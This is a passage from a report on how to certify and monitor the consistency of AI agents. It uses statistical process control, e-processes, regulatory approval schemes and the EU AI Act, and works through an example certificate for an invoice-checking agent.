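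For a certificate, the choice of baseline depends on the signal. A certified failure rate of 2% stays the same however much the agent learns, so the chart that checks it needs a fixed baseline. Moving limits suit signals such as wording or embeddings, for which the customer has no specification and only wants to know about sudden changes.

A fixed baseline also becomes outdated after a planned change. If an update cuts the refund agent's failure rate to 1% and the customer keeps the old limits, a later return to 2% will look normal. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent whenever its underlying model changes, discard its baseline and collect a new one before it resumes work. This is expensive, but it keeps a person responsible for each change of baseline, whereas moving limits adjust automatically.

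### Monitoring as sequential change detection

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes monitoring language models with sequential change detection, the branch of statistics that grew out of CUSUM charts. The operator scores each completed interaction, for example on task success, user corrections or safety. A detection statistic summarises the scores so far and triggers an alarm when it first exceeds a threshold. The operator sets the threshold to control false alarms while the system is unchanged, then looks for the statistic that detects a change with the shortest delay.

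Xie's article is a discussion piece without experiments. Its most useful point for certification is that, after an alarm, the operator may have to suspend the old guarantees and rebuild them for the changed system. On this view, a certificate would lapse at the time of the alarm, even if the cause later proves harmless.

It is easy to get the false-alarm rate wrong when checking data repeatedly. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level is valid for one look at a sample whose size was fixed in advance. Running such a test on fresh data every day for a month gives a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Tests that are valid at any stopping time avoid this problem, and how they work can be explained with a bet.

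An e-process can test whether the refund agent's failure rate has risen above 2%. It is the running balance of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the agent has got worse. Each failed run doubles the balance, and each success multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. If the failure rate is still 2%, the expected multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, from 1939, the chance of the balance ever reaching 20 dollars is then at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. If the failure rate is 4% from the start, the balance reaches 20 dollars after roughly 400 runs.

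The simple bet works poorly when the change comes late. After 1,000 healthy runs, the balance has typically shrunk to a fifth of a cent, and detecting a doubled failure rate then takes about 1,200 runs. A CUSUM chart tracks a rescaled logarithm of such a balance but avoids this problem because its total never falls below the starting value. E-detectors avoid it by starting a new bet at every step and combining the balances. They guarantee a minimum average time between false alarms, which is weaker than a limit on the probability of ever having one.

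*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared an e-process with older methods for detecting changes in an LLM judge. The judge regularly re-scored 200 answers that people had already graded, so only a change in the judge could alter the gap between its scores and theirs. The monitoring ran on two datasets. In the test shown here, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores.

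| Method | False alarms when nothing changed | New judge model detected |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated significance test | 75% and 67% of streams | 73% on the first dataset |
| Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM | 8% and 3% | 8% and 40% |
| E-process | 3% and 3% | 97% and 83% |

Li describes the repeated test as standard industry practice, but on the first dataset it raised an alarm before the change in 16 of 60 streams. The Page–Hinkley test controlled false alarms but, unlike the e-process, needed 60 unchanged streams to set its threshold. Its low detection rates don't show that every CUSUM-type chart would perform poorly, since sensitivity depends on the size of shift a chart is tuned to detect. The e-process was also slow, with a median delay of about 500 items.

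Betting also lets the monitor change what it tests for as data arrive. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, built e-detectors that, before each observation, update their estimate of what has changed. The guarantee is exact only if the distribution of the data before the change is known, and approximate if the monitor has a large enough reference sample. In their experiments, 30 reference examples were enough.

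They tried the method on a known update to an AI system that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, using notes from the 60 days before and after the update. The adaptive monitors detected it substantially faster than monitors with a fixed target. The update mostly improved the drafts, which became shorter and better organised, so doctors less often had to restructure them or delete irrelevant text. The hospital's AI team found the version that described the change in words most useful because it gave them something to investigate.

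### A stable envelope

Vendors have begun to sell control charts for agents. Agent SPC, an early-access product, monitors qualities such as accuracy, tone and hallucination rate (how often the agent makes things up). Its vendor says that these qualities vary "within a stable statistical envelope when the agent is healthy" and that an alarm will come long before users notice a problem, but offers no data for either claim.

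The premise is plausible for some agents. In Tschisgale and Wulff's three months of tests, averages of ten GPT-4o answers varied almost exactly as much as expected by chance. But they tested only one pinned model on one question. Helm and colleagues' agents are a counterexample because they stayed healthy only by leaving their original envelope.

To support the premise, a vendor would have to publish charts of working agents over periods with no known change, with limits set beforehand from earlier data. The alarm rate should then match the rate the limits imply. By the rule used earlier for failure-free runs, 150 days without an alarm would show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur on fewer than 2% of days. One daily chart with three-sigma limits would raise a false alarm about once a year, but six independent charts, one for each of the vendor's dimensions of quality, would together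 raise one about every two months.

The promise of early warning needs a different test. The vendor could introduce known faults, or use past incidents with known dates, such as the three changes to Claude Code, and compare the time of the first alarm with that of the first complaints.

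## What a certificate of consistency could assert

When a control chart raises an alarm, the customer needs to know whether the supplier's certificate still holds, which depends on what the issuer asserted in it.

### Certificates, measurements, forecasts and guarantees

The issuer of a certificate states that a named object meets a named requirement, under stated conditions and for a stated time. The issuer can be the supplier, the customer or an independent body. For the shafts in the first section, the issuer might state that this lathe, at this setting and with this grade of steel, has a Ppk of at least 1.33 until the end of June.

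A certificate of consistency could assert a measurement, a forecast or a guarantee. A measurement describes past runs, such as 4 failures in 1,000 runs last week, and remains true whatever the agent does next. A forecast is about later runs and can turn out wrong even if nobody made a mistake. A guarantee is a promise to make up for failures, for example by refunding the fee. A supplier can give one without measuring anything, as long as the price covers the refunds.

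A certificate is based on a measurement, but buyers read it as a forecast. That reading is reasonable only under the stated conditions and within the time limit. Nobody has to pay if the forecast is wrong unless a contract adds a guarantee.

A certificate can rest on evidence other than a count of failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To show that by counting, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. Aviation also relies on knowledge of the design, and flight-critical software has to execute deterministically. Nobody can yet analyse a language model that way, so an agent's certificate has to rely much more on counted runs.

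### How car makers approve a part

Car makers use the Production Part Approval Process (PPAP), in which a supplier submits evidence from a trial production run before regular deliveries begin. The catalogue entry in ANSI's *AIAG* describes the aim as finding out whether the supplier understands the requirements and whether the process "has the potential to produce product consistently". The word "potential" makes this a modest claim, which suits evidence from a single short run.

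Steiner and colleagues reprint the thresholds from the 1995 manual. They apply to processes that appear stable.

| Ppk in the trial run | Meaning | What the supplier does |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.67 | Probably meets the requirements | Starts production under the approved control plan |
| 1.33 to 1.67 | May not meet them | Starts production with extra attention until an ongoing Cpk of 1.33 is reached |
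| Below 1.33 | Substandard | Corrects the process, and normally inspects more parts in the meantime |

The trial run must have a capability index above 1.67, but regular production only needs to exceed 1.33. Those values put the nearer limit five and four standard deviations from the mean, respectively. A process that just passes the trial can therefore drift by one standard deviation and still satisfy the customer. This allowance resembles the shift of 1.5 standard deviations in the sigma convention, except that here the customer keeps checking the index during production.

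The table has no row for processes that appear unstable. Such a process needs special attention until it is stable and its Cpk has reached 1.33. The separate rule for "chronically unstable" but predictable processes required a Ppk of 1.67.

The output shafts from the section on statistical control show why the order matters. Their Cpk was 1.71 and their Ppk was 1.32, so a supplier free to choose the index could have moved the part from the bottom row of the table to the top by reporting Cpk. But the control chart had a point outside its limits, so the supplier should have looked for the cause before using the table.

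Approval also ends when the process changes. The PPAP manual requires suppliers to notify the customer, and usually to submit new evidence, if they move the tooling to another plant, change a subcontractor or restart tooling that has been idle for a year. The closest equivalents for an agent are a new model snapshot or a move to another host.

### Drug makers keep verifying

Drug manufacturing goes further by continuing validation after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides process validation into three stages in its 2011 guidance. The manufacturer first designs the process, then shows that the actual plant can run it reproducibly, and then collects data for as long as it sells the drug, which the FDA calls continued process verification.

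In that stage the manufacturer tracks raw materials, intermediate products and finished batches, and looks for trends before any batch fails. The guidance recommends heavier sampling until there are enough data to estimate the normal variation. It sets no minimum capability index, but advises that someone trained in statistical process control should plan how the company measures stability and capability.

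A customer could treat a new agent the same way. People might check every decision for the first month, then a tenth of them once the records show how much the failure rate usually varies.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, reserves its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An agent that checks supplier invoices would not normally count as high-risk.

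The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This mainly means consistency over time. Agent A from the section on consistency, which fails at random in 10% of runs, would satisfy this requirement if a 10% failure rate were acceptable and stayed constant. The article also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within them, which could be taken to cover disagreement between runs. It sets no limit for variation over time or between runs. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify wider shortcomings in the article's provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

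These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A supplier of recruitment agents to private firms therefore has a reason to sell early and then avoid significant design changes.

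Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must check it against the requirements in a conformity assessment. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this without an outside body, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the definition as a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

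The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning after their release, if the provider determined and documented the changes in advance. *Recital 128* describes such learning as automatic adaptation. An agent that writes notes for itself might qualify. Installing a new model is not automatic adaptation, so a vendor who does this would have to argue that it had planned for the change in the first assessment.

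Schnurr treats that case as unsettled. In his example, a retailer uses a system that ranks job applicants, and the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version, which significantly changes the system's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on how broad the vendor's first assessment was. He suggests that guidelines could include quantitative performance thresholds to make the answer more predictable. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines.

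Another of his examples shows a limit of certifying systems one at a time. A hospital runs four AI systems in sequence. The vendor of the first, which estimates surgical risk, recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance to make it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward's early-warning system uses that risk score to set its alarm thresholds, so it may now perform worse even though it hasn't changed. An invoice agent that reads a document scanner's output has the same problem, so its certificate should name the scanner's version too.

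The 2026 regulation helps the issuer in one respect. It rewrote the rule requiring a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. That agreement could reasonably include notice of model changes, and a supplier that breaches the rule can face a fine.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

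Since December 2022, US law has allowed medical device manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled software, the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer does not need a new submission to release a change that follows it. The protocol sets the acceptance criteria before the manufacturer builds the new version, and a version that fails them is not released.

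This suits agents better than a rule that any change ends the approval, since models change several times a year. However, it works only for changes that the manufacturer makes or at least knows about. If a model provider alters the serving software without announcing it, nobody triggers the protocol.

### Does any rule ask for a capability index?

No standard or law in force appears to require a capability index or a sigma level for AI. Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but does not specify which metrics to use. The FDA lets manufacturers propose their acceptance criteria. A compliance guide, aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, cites ISO/IEC TS 4213 for measuring classifier performance and ISO/IEC 25059 for a definition of robustness. Albertini and colleagues proposed their index partly because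 ISO/IEC 25059 gives no concrete metrics or thresholds. The technical standards for the AI Act are late, so one of them could still introduce a capability index or sigma level.

NIST's report AI 800-3, introduced in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The second has a wider confidence interval because it also accounts for which questions happened to be in the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark but not across the wider population. A certificate is nearly always about the wider population, since the customer's future invoices won't be the ones in the test.

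NIST also separates between-task from within-task variance, using a regression model fitted to results from 22 language models. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, but they answered individual questions about simple tables more consistently than questions about whether an argument was logically valid.

Two other NIST documents from 2026 concern testing practice more broadly. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on a draft covering language models and agents. NIST (2026) introduced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing AI systems in real use.

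### A certificate for an invoice-checking agent

Suppose a company receives about 1,000 supplier invoices a day. An agent compares each one with the purchase order and the contract, then approves it or holds it for a person to review. The company wants a testing firm to certify with 95% confidence that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of invoices.

The firm records the version of everything in the configuration, from the model snapshot to the accounting software, and turns off the agent's memory. It then draws 1,000 of last quarter's invoices at random and runs the agent once on each, spreading the runs over a full week. Two accountants have already checked every invoice independently, and a third has settled their disagreements. The checking is worth the expense because two mistakes in the answer key could account for half of the failures.

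The agent fails on four invoices, or 0.4%. The upper 95% bound on its failure rate is 0.91%, so the firm can issue the certificate. A fifth failure would have raised the bound to 1.05%. The test is strict, since an agent with a true failure rate of 0.4% would pass it only 63% of the time.

The firm should also report what kind of failures these were. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, safety-critical industries assess the probability of a failure separately from its consequences. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 invoices contained an error, and the agent held 49 of them and approved one. It also wrongly held three correct invoices, which took someone a few minutes each to clear. One miss in 50 is a rate of 2%, with an upper bound of 9.1%. So the evidence that the agent catches errors, which is what the company bought it to do, is much weaker than the overall figure suggests. Software that approved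 every invoice would fail in only 5% of runs, which is 3.1 sigma.

To measure consistency, the firm picks 100 of the invoices at random and runs each ten times. The agent gets 98 of them right every time, fails once on one invoice and twice on another. Two runs of the same invoice disagree about 0.6% of the time, and with 95% confidence, the agent would fail at least once in ten runs on at most 6.2% of invoices. The firm keeps these runs out of the main count because ten runs of one invoice don't show how the agent performs on ten different invoices.

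It also reruns the four invoices that failed in the main test. Two of them, both credit notes, fail every time. A certificate that excludes credit notes would need a fresh sample. Dropping them from this sample would leave two failures and lower the bound to 0.63%, but the supplier would be choosing the exclusion after seeing the results.

The 90-day period of validity is a judgement about how fast the company's invoices change, not the result of a formula. It offers no protection if the provider replaces the model next week, so the certificate also has a monitoring rule. Accountants recheck 100 randomly chosen invoices each working day, or 2,000 in a month of 20 working days, and the certificate lapses if they find 16 failures within a month. If the failure rate stays at 0.4%, the certificate lapses in 0.8% of months. If the rate rises to 1%, the rule detects the rise within the month 84%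 of the time, but it misses a rise to 0.8% nearly half the time.

Some events should end the certificate even if no failures have occurred, including any change to the configuration, a new kind of invoice, and a provider's trial of an unreleased version. Schnurr describes how providers randomly route some users to an updated model to compare versions, so the company would have to keep its account out of such trials.

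The supplier may want a change plan like the FDA's that lets it move to a new snapshot after repeating the test on 1,000 fresh invoices with at most four failures. The plan has to limit the number of attempts. A version that fails on 1% of invoices has a 3% chance of passing a single attempt, but about a 14% chance of passing at least one of five.

### The same test as a single number

Four failures in 1,000 runs convert to 4.15 sigma, which a supplier would round to 4.2. Dividing 4.15 by three gives 1.38, which the supplier can advertise as "Cpk 1.4". The table compares this claim with the full certificate.

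| Item | Certificate | "4.2 sigma" or "Cpk 1.4" alone |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Model snapshot, prompt, settings, tools and other software, with versions | Not stated |
| Tasks | 1,000 random invoices from the last quarter | Not stated |
| Failure | Wrong decision to approve or hold an invoice | Not stated; the supplier may have counted steps instead of runs |
| Test dates | 9 to 15 November 2026 | Not stated |
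| Failure rate | 0.4% | About 0.35% if the reader knows that the 1.5 is included, otherwise 0.0013% |
| Uncertainty | At most 0.91%, with 95% confidence | Not stated |
| Faulty invoices approved | 1 of 50, at most 9.1% | Not stated |
| Consistency | Two runs of one invoice disagree 0.6% of the time | Not stated |
| Validity | Until 14 February 2027 | Not stated |
| Monitoring | 100 rechecks a day; lapses at 16 failures in a month | Not stated |
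| Other events that end it | Any change of configuration, new kinds of invoice, provider trials | Not stated |

The comparison is a little unfair, because a careful supplier could add most of the missing items to the index. The failure-rate row, however, shows a problem with the index itself. A quality engineer who knows Cpk from work on shafts would take 1.4 to mean 13 defects per million, but the agent makes 4,000.

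The supplier can also choose among several indices, all of which this report has described and all of which use the same four failures.

| Method | Index |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Cpk, with success scored as 1, failure as 0 and a limit of 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Albertini and colleagues' index, with a limit of 99% | About 1.5 |
| Sigma level divided by three | 1.4 |
| Borges and Ho | 0.96 |
| Sigma level without the 1.5, divided by three | 0.88 |

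Three of these exceed 1.33 and two fall below 1. Even the advertised 1.4 does not account for sampling error, since the same conversion gives 1.29 for the upper bound of 0.91%.

### Should buyers keep an index?

The best argument for an index is that it fits the way large buyers work. A purchasing department with hundreds of suppliers can't study a test report for each of them. Steiner and colleagues note that an index conveniently reduces complex information to one number, and that companies also use it to decide which problem to fix first and to check whether a change helped. Purchasing staff know what to do with the number because PPAP attaches an action to each range. A shared threshold also stops suppliers from setting their own pass marks after seeing their results. A back office that already records its clerks' mistakes in DPMO could compare an agent with those clerks.

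Most of these benefits come from having an agreed threshold, which doesn't have to be a Cpk. Buyers could agree to approve invoice agents whose upper bound on wrong invoices is below 0.5%, accept those between 0.5% and 1% with extra checking, and refuse the rest. These rules would be as quick to read as PPAP's table. The buyers would also have to decide how many wrong invoices they can tolerate, instead of borrowing 1.33 from an industry with different costs.

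The best argument against an index applies to any single number, including the upper bound. An agent can have a low failure rate and still miss many of the faulty invoices, or make rare mistakes that are very expensive. Rabanser and colleagues use twelve metrics for this reason. But few buyers will read all twelve, and a buyer who gets no summary from the supplier will probably make up a worse one.

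Even for machined parts, Steiner and colleagues want suppliers to send a control chart and a histogram along with Ppk. A comparable minimum for the invoice agent would fit on one page. It would consist of the upper bound of 0.91%, a chart of failures over time, the share of faulty invoices the agent approved and a list of the events that end the certificate.
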